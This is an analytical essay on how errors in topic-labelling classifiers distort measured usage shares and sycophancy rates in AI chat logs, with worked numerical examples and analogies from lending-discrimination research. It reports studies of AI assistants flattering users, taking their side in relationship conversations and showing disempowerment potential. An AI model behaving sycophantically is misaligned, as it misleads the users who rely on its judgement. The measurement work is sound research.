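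Experts who read only the texts on which the models disagree would miss the errors that all the models share. In Kwon and Zou's comparison, all three models agreed on 63% of texts. If 10% of those labels were wrong, about 6% of all texts would carry an error that neither voting nor measuring disagreement could find. People therefore also need to check a random sample of the unanimous labels.

### Changing the model during a series

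Companies replace their models often, and a new labelling model can make usage appear to change. Suppose a company reports each month what share of conversations concerns relationships, and the true share is steady at 2%. Through June, it uses a model with 80% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate, which gives a labelled share of 2.1%. In July, it switches to a model with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. The labelled share rises to 2.8%, and a reader would conclude that the share of relationship conversations had grown by a third in a month.

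The company can avoid this by having both models label the same conversations from before and after the switch. The table shows what the labelled shares would be if the true share did rise, from 2.0% in June to 2.5% in July.

| | June conversations | July conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| **New model** | 2.8% | 3.2% |

The published series would rise 1.1 points, from 2.1% to 3.2%. In either row, where the model stays the same, the rise is 0.4 points. In the June column, where the conversations stay the same, the new model adds 0.7 points. Switching models therefore accounts for about two thirds of the apparent growth.

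The overlapping sample has to be large if the domain is rare. Suppose the two models disagree about the relationships label on 1.5% of conversations. With 1,000 conversations from June, the 95% margin of error on the 0.7-point difference is about 0.8 points, so the company could not tell whether the switch had any effect. With 10,000, the margin falls to about 0.24 points. It would be about 0.43 points if each model labelled a separate sample of 10,000 instead of the same conversations. Like a test of several wordings, this comparison works on private logs.

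The company should relabel its whole history with the new model rather than multiply all its older figures by the June ratio of 2.8 to 2.1, because that ratio depends on how common the domain is. With the same error rates and a true share of 1%, the two models would assign 1.3% and 1.9% of conversations to the domain, a ratio of nearly 1.5 instead of 1.3. If relabelling everything costs too much, the company can relabel samples from several months. It needs to produce the overlapping labels while the old model is still available. Both models should label the same surviving conversations, since users may have deleted some after the first labelling.

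Models can differ in which conversations they label. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used GPT-4o, which returned nothing for conversations above its input limit and sometimes gave answers in an invalid format. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* used GPT-5.6 Luna with a minimum confidence of 0.7 and counted only conversations with a complete set of accepted labels. A replacement model that accepts longer inputs or gives higher confidence scores would label conversations that the old model left out. If long conversations are more often about relationships, including them would raise that domain's share even if the two models agreed on every conversation they both labelled. The overlap should therefore include conversations that only one model could label.

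A provider may also update a model without changing its name. Recording a dated version, as *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* does for GPT-5.4, helps to rule this out. Relabelling one fixed set of conversations every month also helps, since any lasting change in the share assigned to each topic must come from the classifier.

Labelling an entire period afterwards with one model avoids a break in the series when models change. OpenAI did this with GPT-5-mini. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did the same for more than three years of conversations, so a change of model cannot explain why expressive conversations grew from a few percent to about a fifth. The classifier could still have exaggerated the growth if users began to combine personal disclosures with practical requests more often, because this would have increased its false positives.

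Even a perfect overlap cannot show which model is closer to the truth. In the example, the old model's June estimate of 2.1% is closer to the true 2.0% than the new model's 2.8%, although the new model finds more of the real relationship conversations. Only human reference labels could show that the old model's missed conversations and false positives cancel out.

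## Does a check on public conversations hold for private ones?

A score from public conversations holds for private ones only if the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. Researchers can rarely confirm this, because privacy rules usually keep them from reading the logs they classify. Chatterji and colleagues never saw ChatGPT users' messages, even with personal details removed. They reported a kappa of 0.56 for GPT-5-mini's labels on public WildChat conversations, and readers have to assume that the model did about as well on ChatGPT's private traffic.

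### What researchers read instead

WildChat's users got free access to GPT models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. People who find a chatbot there are probably more technical than most, and anyone with an embarrassing medical question has a reason to ask it elsewhere.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* applied the same classifiers to WildChat and to private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. At the end of the study periods, in late summer 2024, simple factual lookups made up 49% of Copilot conversations and 17% of WildChat conversations. Requests to write text made up 12% of Copilot conversations and 55% of WildChat conversations. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain gaps of that size. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Many WildChat prompts also followed identical templates, as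 if software had sent them, and these became so common that the researchers discarded everything from September 2024 onwards.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the tool now called Anthropic Insights, compared conversations on Claude.ai with two public collections. Coding was common in all three. WildChat contained many requests for prompts to give Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes mostly from a website for comparing models, contained more attempts to test what the models would do.

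Publishers also remove some conversations from these collections. WildChat's largest public release omits conversations that a filter marked as toxic, and the LMSYS researchers removed those with personal information. Either rule could exclude a conversation in which a woman describes her husband's threats, so a check on public data may miss some of the hardest relationship conversations.

Conversations shared through a feedback button have a different bias. People press the button mostly when an answer delights or annoys them, so these conversations over-represent strong reactions. Anthropic's researchers used such conversations to check their classifiers for emotional support and personal guidance. The bias is especially problematic for sycophancy classifiers, because flattery may be why a user pressed the button.

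Donated conversations, such as those that paid volunteers gave to the study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, include more routine use, but people with something to hide are less likely to volunteer. Synthetic conversations avoid the privacy problem, and the researcher knows the right label in advance because a model wrote each conversation on a requested topic. But they are probably too easy to classify, because a model asked for a conversation about debt will usually keep to debt, while a real user might start with debt and move on to their marriage.

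### When a score carries over

In the simplest case, public and private conversations differ only in how common each domain is. The earlier classifier for emotional support has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows its results on 10,000 public conversations, where emotional support is fairly common, and on 10,000 private ones, where it is rare.

| | Public | Private |
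|---|---|---|
| **True share of emotional support** | 10% | 2% |
| **Correctly given the label** | 900 of 1,000 | 180 of 200 |
| **Wrongly given the label** | 90 of 9,000 | 98 of 9,800 |
| **Precision** | 91% | 65% |
| **Accuracy** | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| **Kappa** | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are the same in both columns, but precision is lower for the private logs. A company that applied the public precision to its private logs would expect about one label in eleven to be wrong, when in fact one in three would be. Kappa also falls, while accuracy rises slightly, because the private logs contain more of the conversations that the classifier can easily rule out.

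The false-positive rate carries over to private conversations only if the mix of other domains is also the same. Suppose the classifier mistakes 5% of career conversations for emotional support but only 0.1% of coding conversations. If 10% of the other conversations are about careers and the rest are about coding, the false-positive rate for emotional support is 0.6%. If 40% are about careers, it is 2.1%, even though the classifier's error rate on each domain hasn't changed. Researchers can adjust for this if they know how often the classifier gives each label to conversations from each domain, which requires reading enough conversations from every domain.

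Such an adjustment fails if the conversations within a domain also differ between the public and private sets. Suppose the classifier finds 95% of short emotional conversations but only 60% of long ones, in which the user often asks for something practical as well. If 90% of the public emotional conversations are short but only 40% of the private ones are, the classifier's sensitivity falls from about 92% on the public set to 74% on the private set. Both figures that seemed safe to carry over may therefore be wrong.

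A researcher who knows the lengths can score short and long conversations separately. But private conversations may also differ from public ones in language, style and subject, and some may have no public counterpart. If those with no counterpart make up a fifth of a domain and the classifier finds 90% of the rest, its overall sensitivity could be from 72% to 92%, depending on how many of that fifth it finds.

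### Measured differences between public collections

Public collections differ in much more than their mix of domains, according to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, published in October 2026. Two researchers at Berkeley took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections and removed duplicates and telltale marks, such as the tags that replace names. They then trained a simple classifier to guess from the user's messages alone which collection a conversation came from. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. It could distinguish ShareChat from ShareGPT 87% of the time, even though both are collections of conversations that users had shared publicly.

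Conversation length explained little of the classifier's accuracy. In one set of three collections, it identified which collection a conversation came from 73% of the time using all the user's messages, and 69% using only the opening message. Given only the number of turns and words, it was right 39% of the time, barely above the 33% expected by chance.

Differences in topic also explained surprisingly little of the difference between collections. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna label conversations from WildChat, LMSYS and ShareGPT by topic, by what the user wanted done and by how later messages followed from earlier ones. Arts and entertainment appeared in 62% of WildChat conversations and 36% of LMSYS conversations, but health and relationships appeared in 35% to 37% of conversations in all three collections. The researchers then selected conversations so that each pair of collections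 matched on all these categories and on average length. The classifier could still tell which collection a conversation came from 75% to 83% of the time, only three to six percentage points less than before the matching.

This is good evidence against assuming that two collections differ only in their mix of domains. Some of the remaining difference may still come from subject matter, because the researchers used only nine broad topics. Two collections could have equal shares of health and relationships, but one might contain mostly diet plans and the other mostly break-ups, which would not be equally easy to label.

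The evidence is weaker on whether domain labels get worse. Phrasing could reveal where a conversation came from without making its subject less clear. The researchers did not test domain classifiers, but they trained models to imitate users. The easier it was to tell two collections apart, the worse a model trained on one predicted the users in the other, with a correlation of at least 0.80 across 21 pairs. A similar effect on domain labels seems likely, but its size is unknown. All the collections were public, so the results also don't show how much any of them differs from a company's private logs.

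The topic shares also depend on the study's minimum confidence for labels. This cut-off tends to remove ambiguous conversations, so accuracy measured on the rest can overstate the classifier's overall accuracy. For example, if a model is right on 95% of the 800 conversations it labels confidently and on 60% of the other 200, its accuracy on all 1,000 is 88%. If 40% of the conversations in private logs fell below the cut-off, the same rates would give 81%. Anyone who reuses an accuracy score from confident labels needs to apply the same cut-off and report how many conversations it removes.

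### A borrowed check in Australia

In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's prompts to sort 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat by topic, intent and relation to work. They report that they did not check these labels by hand, because OpenAI had already developed and validated the prompts.

Borrowing OpenAI's check for the Australian study is partly defensible because the check used WildChat messages. In that respect, its score fits the study better than it fits ChatGPT's private traffic. But only 61% of the Australian conversations are in English, with 11% in Persian and 6% in Chinese, and the check's 149 messages are far too few to give a separate score for each language. The topic mix also differs. Practical Guidance makes up 15% of the Australian conversations, compared with 29% in OpenAI's global figures, and Self-Expression 17%,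 compared with 7.5%.

The missing check matters most for the rise in Self-Expression, one of the study's more striking results. Self-Expression was generally below 10% of monthly conversations through 2023 and most of 2024, then rose to 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that people may have broadened their use of ChatGPT as they got used to it. However, the rise falls entirely within the months that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excludes because of automated prompts. Conversations labelled as greetings and small talk, which count as Self-Expression, also averaged only 1.05 turns. Software that sent short test messages could produce the same pattern. No score from OpenAI's check can settle which explanation is right, but reading a hundred of the June conversations probably would.

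Ma and colleagues checked the labels they designed themselves, which sorted 1,288 conversations about Australia into domains such as education, housing and healthcare. On 100 randomly chosen conversations, the kappa between the model's labels and human annotations was 0.715. Only 2.7% of the 1,288 conversations concerned healthcare, so a random sample of 100 would include about three. The score is therefore almost no evidence of how well the model labels healthcare conversations.

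Copilot's domain labels also rely on a validation score from another study. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* based its domain prompt closely on one by Wan and colleagues, who found in 2024 that GPT-4's labels agreed with a human consensus at a kappa of 0.70. But the Copilot study used GPT-4o mini and a slightly different prompt, so the score was not measured on its own classifier.

### Anthropic's checks since 2024

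For the original validation of Clio, Anthropic's staff read 200 private conversations and compared them with Claude's summaries. Half were chosen at random and half had been flagged by safety software. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. With only 100 random conversations, the 95% interval for the 93% is 86% to 97%. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations with several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests, which is direct evidence that length can affect the labels.

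The staff also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned group. If errors in summarizing and grouping were independent, Clio would have handled about 90% of random conversations correctly at both steps.

Tamkin and colleagues then tested the whole process on 19,476 synthetic conversations, which Claude wrote in 15 languages from 20 known topics such as financial planning. Clio summarised and grouped the conversations, then assigned each group to one of the 20 topics. It was right for 94% of conversations, with accuracy ranging from 93% in Georgian to 95% in English. On a similar set covering 18 harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's reluctance to write such conversations, which made the test data worse.

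The 94% would be a poor guide to rare domains in real traffic, because Claude both wrote and sorted the test conversations, and each topic made up a substantial share of them. If the 20 topics were equally common and the errors were spread evenly among them, the precision of each label would also be 94%. With the same error rates, precision would be 60% for a topic that made up only 0.5% of conversations.

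Using a score to support answers to a different kind of question is even riskier, so Anthropic warned in its August 2026 guidance against citing Clio's topic scores to support results about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

Anthropic published the guidance with the results of a pilot programme for outside researchers, which is described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers could not read these conversations, so Anthropic first ran their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. They could revise the questions one last time before a legal and privacy review and the full run on Claude users' conversations. Anthropic staff then reviewed the resulting groups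 before sharing them.

Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, even though the labelling tool was the same. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's larger share of casual and creative use. Its own teams revise their questions many times over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews made this impractical for the outside groups. Anthropic's post does not report how many questions failed, so it gives no estimate of how often a check on WildChat fails to hold for private conversations.

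WildChat was probably least suitable for METR, because it contains ordinary chatbot conversations and METR studied sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent. METR checked one of its questions another way, by having Claude estimate how long tasks would take without AI and comparing the estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers. The estimates correlated with the known times, which makes them useful for ranking tasks by length. But they would correlate just as well if they were all twice as long as the known times, and the developers in the earlier study may have worked on different tasks from Claude Code's users.

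### Choosing public conversations that resemble private ones

A company could make a public check more relevant by choosing the conversations more carefully. It could train a classifier to distinguish its private logs from a public collection, which requires no one to read the logs, and then have people check the public conversations that look most like private ones. The researchers behind *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* used this approach to choose training data for their imitation users. They gave each available conversation the weight

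weight = *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

where *s* is the probability, according to the classifier, that the conversation belongs to the target collection. A conversation with an *s* of 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with an *s* of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25. For all seven collections, the models predicted users' messages better when the researchers chose the training data this way than when they chose the same amount at random.

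The method is untested for validation but seems worth trying. It would require people to read many more conversations if few public ones resembled the private ones. If people have read 100 public conversations, and 10 have a weight of 4 while 90 have a weight of 0.25, the weighted score is only about as precise as one from 24 equally weighted conversations. And if the public collection contains no conversations of some kind, such as long conversations about a diagnosis, weighting cannot supply them. Someone would have to read private ones, with the users' consent or under strict controls, as Anthropic's staff did for 200 conversations in 2024.

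## How do wrong domain labels distort sycophancy and failure rates?

A wrong domain label leaves the overall sycophancy rate unchanged, because the conversation still counts once in the total. It does move the conversation, and any sycophancy in it, from one domain's rate to another's. The rate that a researcher observes under a label is therefore an average of the true rates in all the domains mixed together under it:

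observed rate = Σ (share of the label that comes from domain *k* × true rate in domain *k*)

The sum runs over all true domains. The formula assumes non-differential error, meaning that within each true domain the classifier is just as likely to mislabel a sycophantic conversation as any other.

In an invented example, 10,000 guidance conversations include 1,200 about relationships, of which 25% are sycophantic, and 8,800 about other subjects, of which 7% are sycophantic. The domain classifier has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The table shows how it labels the conversations, with the rounded number of sycophantic ones in brackets.

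| | Classifier: relationships | Classifier: another domain | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth: relationships** | 1,020 (255) | 180 (45) | 25% |
| **Truth: another domain** | 176 (12) | 8,624 (604) | 7% |
| **Total** | 1,196 (267) | 8,804 (649) | |
| **Observed rate** | 22.4% | 7.4% | |

The classifier labels 1,196 conversations "relationships", only four fewer than the true number, because the 176 false positives almost make up for the 180 it misses. A usage share based on these labels would be nearly perfect. The sycophancy rate is less accurate, because about 15% of the conversations under the label come from domains with a rate of 7%:

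0.853 × 25% + 0.147 × 7% = 22.4%

The missed conversations raise the rate for the other domains only from 7% to 7.4%, because those domains already contain more than 8,000 conversations. The gap between relationships and the other domains shrinks from 18 points to 15.

The distortion is worse for rare domains, whose labels are less precise. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 conversations are medical, and the assistant fails in 20% of those and 4% of the rest. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, the classifier would correctly label 170 medical conversations and mislabel 196 others as medical. The observed failure rate would be 11.4% instead of 20%.

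Whether wrong labels raise or lower a domain's observed sycophancy rate depends on which domains the classifier confuses. If all 176 false positives in the relationships example came from spirituality, and 38% of them were sycophantic, the observed rate for relationships would be 26.9% instead of 22.4%. Wrong labels can also change which of two domains has the higher observed rate. Suppose 5% of career conversations and 4% of 800 personal development conversations are sycophantic. If the classifier's only mistake is to label 120 relationship conversations as personal development, the observed rate for personal development rises to 6.7%, above the rate for career.

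### When the behaviour affects the label

The result can be quite different if the error is differential, meaning that the classifier's mistakes depend on whether the assistant was sycophantic. Suppose the same classifier finds all 300 sycophantic relationship conversations and 720 of the other 900. It still finds 1,020 in total and adds 176 from other domains, but about 312 of the 1,196 are now sycophantic. The observed rate is 26.1%, above the true 25%, and the gap grows to 19 points.

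Both versions have the same confusion matrix, so a researcher who checked only the domain labels would measure 85% sensitivity and 85% precision, and could not tell whether the published rate was too low or too high.

Differential error is likely when the domain classifier reads the assistant's replies, because the replies can change what a conversation is about. For example, a woman might ask whether to turn down a promotion because her husband does not want to move. If Claude talks about salary and prospects, the conversation remains mostly about her career. If Claude agrees that her husband is selfish, she may spend the next ten messages on her marriage, making relationships the most prominent topic. The relationships label would then be correct under Anthropic's rule, but the sycophancy rate for relationships would be high partly because sycophancy had turned other conversations into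 relationship conversations.

Assigning the domain and sycophancy labels in one pass creates a further risk, because the model's answer to one question can influence its answer to the other. If the assistant took the user's side against her husband, the model may be more likely to label the conversation as both sycophantic and about relationships. Anthropic does not say whether one pass produced both labels in its guidance study. Separate passes would remove this influence, but the same replies could still affect both labels.

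Labelling the domain from the user's first message alone would prevent the replies from affecting the label, but errors could still be differential. A bitter, one-sided account of a quarrel is easy to recognise as a relationship conversation, and may also most often lead an assistant to take sides. A short question about whether to invite a sister to a wedding is harder to classify and gives the assistant less to agree with. The classifier would then mostly miss conversations with a low sycophancy rate.

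Errors can also lower the observed rate. If the classifier found only 225 of the 300 sycophantic conversations and 795 of the others, the observed rate would be 19.8%. This could happen if sycophantic conversations tended to be long and cover several subjects.

### The same problem in lending

Discrimination researchers have studied this problem for years. American credit card and car loan companies may not ask applicants for their race, but they must show they do not discriminate by it. Regulators have therefore guessed each customer's race from their surname and address, then compared outcomes between the guessed groups. They used this method to support a $98 million fine against a car lender. The method was controversial, partly because studies suggested it exaggerated the disparities.

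*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains how guessed group labels can exaggerate the gap between two groups' rates. In one example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group. A researcher who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood will find rates of 100% and 0%. The gap grows from 40 points to 100 because the neighbourhood determines both the guessed group and the loan decision.

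The equivalent for conversations would be a cue that affects both the domain label and the assistant's behaviour. If a classifier labelled every conversation that mentioned a partner "relationships", and the assistant was sycophantic mainly when someone mentioned a partner, the labels would exaggerate the difference in sycophancy between relationships and career in the same way.

For a single domain, Chen and colleagues' formula for the bias simplifies to:

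observed rate − true rate = (1 − precision) × (*a* − *f*) + (1 − sensitivity) × (*f* − *m*)

Here *f* is the sycophancy rate among the relationship conversations the classifier finds, *m* is the rate among those it misses, and *a* is the rate among the conversations it wrongly adds from other domains. Labeling errors raise the observed rate if the added conversations are more sycophantic than the ones found, and also if the ones found are more sycophantic than the ones missed. If the two effects have opposite signs, the larger one determines whether the observed rate is too high or too low.

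In the non-differential example, *f* and *m* are both 25% and *a* is 7%, so the added conversations lower the rate by 2.6 points and the missed ones have no effect. In the differential example, *f* is 29.4% and *m* is zero. The added conversations lower the rate by 3.3 points, but missing only non-sycophantic conversations raises it by 4.4 points. The two effects would cancel if the classifier found about 96% of the sycophantic relationship conversations and 81% of the others. A difference of that size seems possible, so researchers should not assume that mislabelling made a published rate too low.

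Chen and colleagues tested their theory on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded each applicant's race. They guessed race from the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract, a small census area. These guesses exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones. This happened because the method could identify the race of black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group was a large majority, and those applicants had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere. Similarly, a classifier that recognises only obvious relationship conversations would exaggerate the sycophancy rate for that domain if the assistant was more sycophantic in those conversations than in those it misses.

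Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, prove what looks like the opposite result. They show that assigning people to their most likely racial group always shrinks the gap between two groups, provided that the outcome does not depend on a person's name once their race and location are known. The gap shrinks in proportion to the total error:

lost part of the gap = true gap × (share of wrong labels in one group + share of wrong labels in the other)

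In the example with 10,000 conversations, about 15% of the "relationships" labels and 2% of the others are wrong, so the 18-point gap shrinks by about 17%, or three points. The two results are compatible because Chasalow and colleagues assume non-differential error, while the exaggeration that Chen and colleagues found arises when that assumption fails.

Their assumption is easier to defend for surnames than for conversations. A surname probably has little direct influence on how someone votes, for example. But if a domain classifier's input is the whole conversation, it includes any sycophancy, so the classifier's errors could easily depend on that sycophancy.

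Many failure rates also cover only some of the conversations in a domain, such as those in which the user pushed back. In *De-Biasing the Bias*, a study of algorithms that support medical decisions, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) found that the bias in such rates depends on the average labelling error among the failures and among the other cases the rate covers. A domain classifier could therefore label most conversations correctly and still distort the failure rate under pushback, if pushback made the subject harder to identify.

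### Errors by the behaviour classifier

Even with perfect domain labels, two domains with the same true rate can have very different observed rates if the behaviour classifier misses more cases or produces more false positives in one of them. Suppose the assistant is sycophantic in 7% of conversations in every domain, and the classifier always detects 90% of these. If its false-positive rate is 3% in most domains and 20% in relationships, the observed rates will be 9% and 25%. These match the overall and relationships rates in Anthropic's guidance study, even though the assistant in the example is equally sycophantic in every domain.

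A behaviour classifier might have more false positives in conversations about relationships because it mistakes sympathy for agreement. If a man writes that his wife has left him, a good reply might acknowledge his pain without blaming her. A classifier that looks for frankness and pushback could count that reply as sycophantic. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIGS* that several sycophancy benchmarks make this mistake. Their benchmark, also called FIGS, scores sycophancy separately from whether a reply responds properly to the user's feelings.

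In one experiment, eight models were instructed to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight, but the models also ignored or dismissed users' feelings more often. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of sycophantic failures fell from 64% to 7%, while its rate of failing to respond properly to feelings rose from 5.5% to 42%. A classifier that confuses sympathy with sycophancy would exaggerate the drop in sycophancy.

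Anthropic's other results make it unlikely that such errors explain the whole difference between domains. The seven domains other than relationships and spirituality have an average observed rate of about 5%. Their false-positive rate can hardly be higher than that, because the observed rate includes false positives. If their false-positive rate were 2%, and the classifier detected 90% of sycophantic conversations, their true rate would be just under 4%. For relationships to have the same true rate, its false-positive rate would have to be about 22%, eleven times as high. A false-positive rate of 10% in relationships is more plausible, and would make the true rate there about 19%, compared with the observed 25%.

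Anthropic suggests that users' pushback helps explain the high sycophancy rate in relationship conversations. Pushback is six percentage points more common there, but if it had the same effect in every domain, that difference would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a point, a very small part of the gap. Claude may give way more easily when users push back about relationships, or something else about these conversations may matter more. The figures would also fit a classifier that more readily labels responses as sycophantic when the conversation is about relationships.

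The classifier may also miss more sycophancy in some domains. In law or medicine, detecting it sometimes requires knowledge of the right answer that the assistant abandoned to please the user. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the false-positive rate is 2% in two domains. If the classifier detects 90% of cases in one and 50% in the other, the observed rates will be 10.8% and 6.8%, and the second domain will look safer only because the classifier misses more of its failures.

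An overall validation score can hide differences in a judge model's accuracy between domains. In FIGS, agreement between the judge and human labels of sycophancy was 0.63 on held-out test conversations, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement among humans was 0.60 on a different set of conversations. The judge therefore seems about as reliable as a person overall, but a judge that was excellent on technical subjects and poor on family quarrels could get the same score.

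### Conversations that receive no label

Some conversations drop out of a study because the labelling model refuses to label them, they exceed its length limit, or its confidence score is too low. If sycophancy is more or less common in these conversations than in the rest, the observed rate will be wrong even if every remaining label is correct.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and other classifiers to guess the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names, then compared the guesses with the race the voters had reported. Haiku labelled only about half of the voters in the four main racial groups, and when it did, it was right about 89% of the time. Pyethnicity, a program trained on voter records, labelled all of them and was right 78.5% of the time. But on the voters whom both labelled, pyethnicity was right 90% of the time, so Haiku's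 apparent advantage came from skipping difficult names.

Skipping them also distorted comparisons between groups. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels made the difference about 10.3 years. To find the cause, Pipal and colleagues split the error into two parts:

total error = error from wrong labels + error from missing labels

They calculated the second part, the error from missing labels, by using the voters' true race but counting only those Haiku had labelled. Missing labels accounted for 4.4 of the extra 6.0 years. Haiku had answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so the Black voters who remained were younger than average. When the researchers filled in the missing labels with pyethnicity's, the error in the age difference almost disappeared.

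Wrong labels mattered more for political party. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 53 points, and every classifier's labels understated it, by 36% to 65%. Weighting each voter by the probability of belonging to each race, instead of choosing a single label, understated it even more. Filling in Haiku's missing labels increased its understatement of the gap from 19 points to 26, so a fix for missing labels can improve one comparison and worsen another based on the same data.

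Missing labels could easily distort sycophancy rates, because sycophancy often develops late in a conversation. In FIGS, 94% of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the assistant's first reply. If a labelling model cannot process very long conversations, it may lose many of those in which the assistant eventually became sycophantic. Suppose 300 of 1,200 relationship conversations are sycophantic, and the model drops 30% of those 300 but only 5% of the other 900. The observed rate would fall from 25% to 19.7%, even if every assigned label were correct.

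Classifiers may also refuse more often on some subjects than others. When Pipal and colleagues added a voter's county to the request, the name became more informative, but Haiku labelled only 31% of voters. They suggest that models refuse more often when a request seems to concern an identifiable person. A conversation about a divorce, full of names and places, might also draw more refusals.

Requiring high confidence causes a similar problem. When Chen and colleagues raised the probability needed to label an applicant in the mortgage data from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and racial gaps were exaggerated even more. The stricter rule kept mostly people in highly segregated tracts, whose approval rates were least typical of their group. A domain classifier with a strict cut-off would likewise keep the clearest relationship conversations, whose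 sycophancy rate may not be typical of the domain.

### Which rankings survive?

If the domain errors are non-differential and the behaviour labels are right, every observed rate is an average of true rates, so it can't be higher than the highest true rate. The 38% for spirituality in Anthropic's study would then mean that at least one domain had a true rate of 38% or more.

Under the same assumptions, a comparison between one domain and all the others combined keeps its direction as long as the classifier's sensitivity exceeds its false-positive rate, which is a very easy condition to meet. Comparisons between two individual domains are less reliable, as the example with career and personal development showed.

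The next table applies this to Anthropic's figures and shows what the true rates would be if the mislabeled conversations came from domains with a sycophancy rate of 5%.

| Share of the domain's labels that are right | Relationships, observed rate 25% | Spirituality, observed rate 38% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26% | 40% |
| 85% | 29% | 44% |
| 70% | 34% | 52% |

With errors like these, Anthropic's published rates would be too low in both domains. The relationships rate could match the spirituality rate only if about 39% of the relationships labels were wrong and all of the spirituality labels were right. That seems unlikely, because Baek and colleagues found in their audit that relational labels were almost always right, although they used a different taxonomy.

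Differential errors could change the order of the two domains much more easily. The published percentages imply that spirituality had about 1,500 conversations, of which 570 were sycophantic, and relationships had about 4,500, of which 1,130 were. If 200 of the sycophantic conversations in spirituality really belonged in relationships, the two rates would be equal, at about 28%. Those 200 are about half a percent of all the guidance conversations. A tarot reading about whether an ex-boyfriend will come back could reasonably go in either domain, and an assistant that treats the cards as evidence would probably count as sycophantic. The rule for labeling such conversations could therefore determine which domain ranks first.

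Differential domain errors would have to be far larger to explain why relationships ranks above the other seven domains. About 840 of its 1,130 sycophantic conversations would have to belong in other domains. Domain errors are therefore unlikely to explain this ranking, but a behaviour classifier that flags sycophancy too often in relationships conversations could still produce much of the difference.

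Another study of Claude also found the highest rate, in this case of "disempowerment potential", among conversations about relationships. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use this term for a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over the user's personal decisions. They rated it from "none" to "severe" in 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The share rated moderate or severe was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness, and below 1% for software development.

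Sharma and colleagues also describe checks on the severity ratings and on an earlier screening step, but these checks don't measure how often a conversation received the right domain. More than 95% of the severity ratings by Claude Opus 4.5 were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The domain rates also depend on the boundary between "mild" and "moderate", where a one-level error changes the result.

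In the screening step, Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. It kept almost 90% of those rated moderate or severe on disempowerment potential or on related factors such as the user's vulnerability. If the losses were even across domains, they would lower every rate slightly. If the screen kept 95% of the relevant relationship conversations but only 70% of the relevant software ones, correcting for the losses would still leave a wide gap, with rates of about 8.4% for relationships and at most 1.4% for software.

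The gap between relationships and software should also remain despite ordinary domain errors, because non-differential mixing would make the two rates more alike. But part of the gap comes from how the researchers defined the behaviour. On their scale for handing over decisions, an assistant that helps only with technical or low-stakes tasks is rated "none", so most programming help would get the lowest rating however much the user relied on it. The two domains at about 5% are too close to rank, and their distance from the 8% for relationships could depend on how the classifier labels conversations about, say, a partner's illness.

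Domain errors could also affect Sharma and colleagues' results on change over time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with user feedback, they found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The domains with the highest rates became more common, but rates within those domains also rose, so they conclude that a change in the mix of domains cannot explain the whole increase.

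Mislabelling weakens this argument somewhat, because a label becomes more precise as its domain becomes more common. The earlier classifier has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If the true sycophancy rates stayed at 25% for relationships and 7% for other conversations, but relationships grew from 4% to 8% of conversations, the observed rate for relationships would rise from 18.5% to 21.2% even though the assistant's behaviour had not changed. Sharma and colleagues also report that high-risk domains tended to have higher rates of disempowerment potential in months when they were more popular. Labelling errors would also produce that pattern, although they may account for only a small part of it.

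FIGS avoids errors in domain labels by choosing the domain before generating each conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote scenarios for six domains and had a model play a user who tries to win the assistant's agreement over five messages. The 390 sycophancy scenarios include about 65 per domain. Sycophancy was most frequent in conversations about family, friends and social life, and least frequent in those about science and technology.

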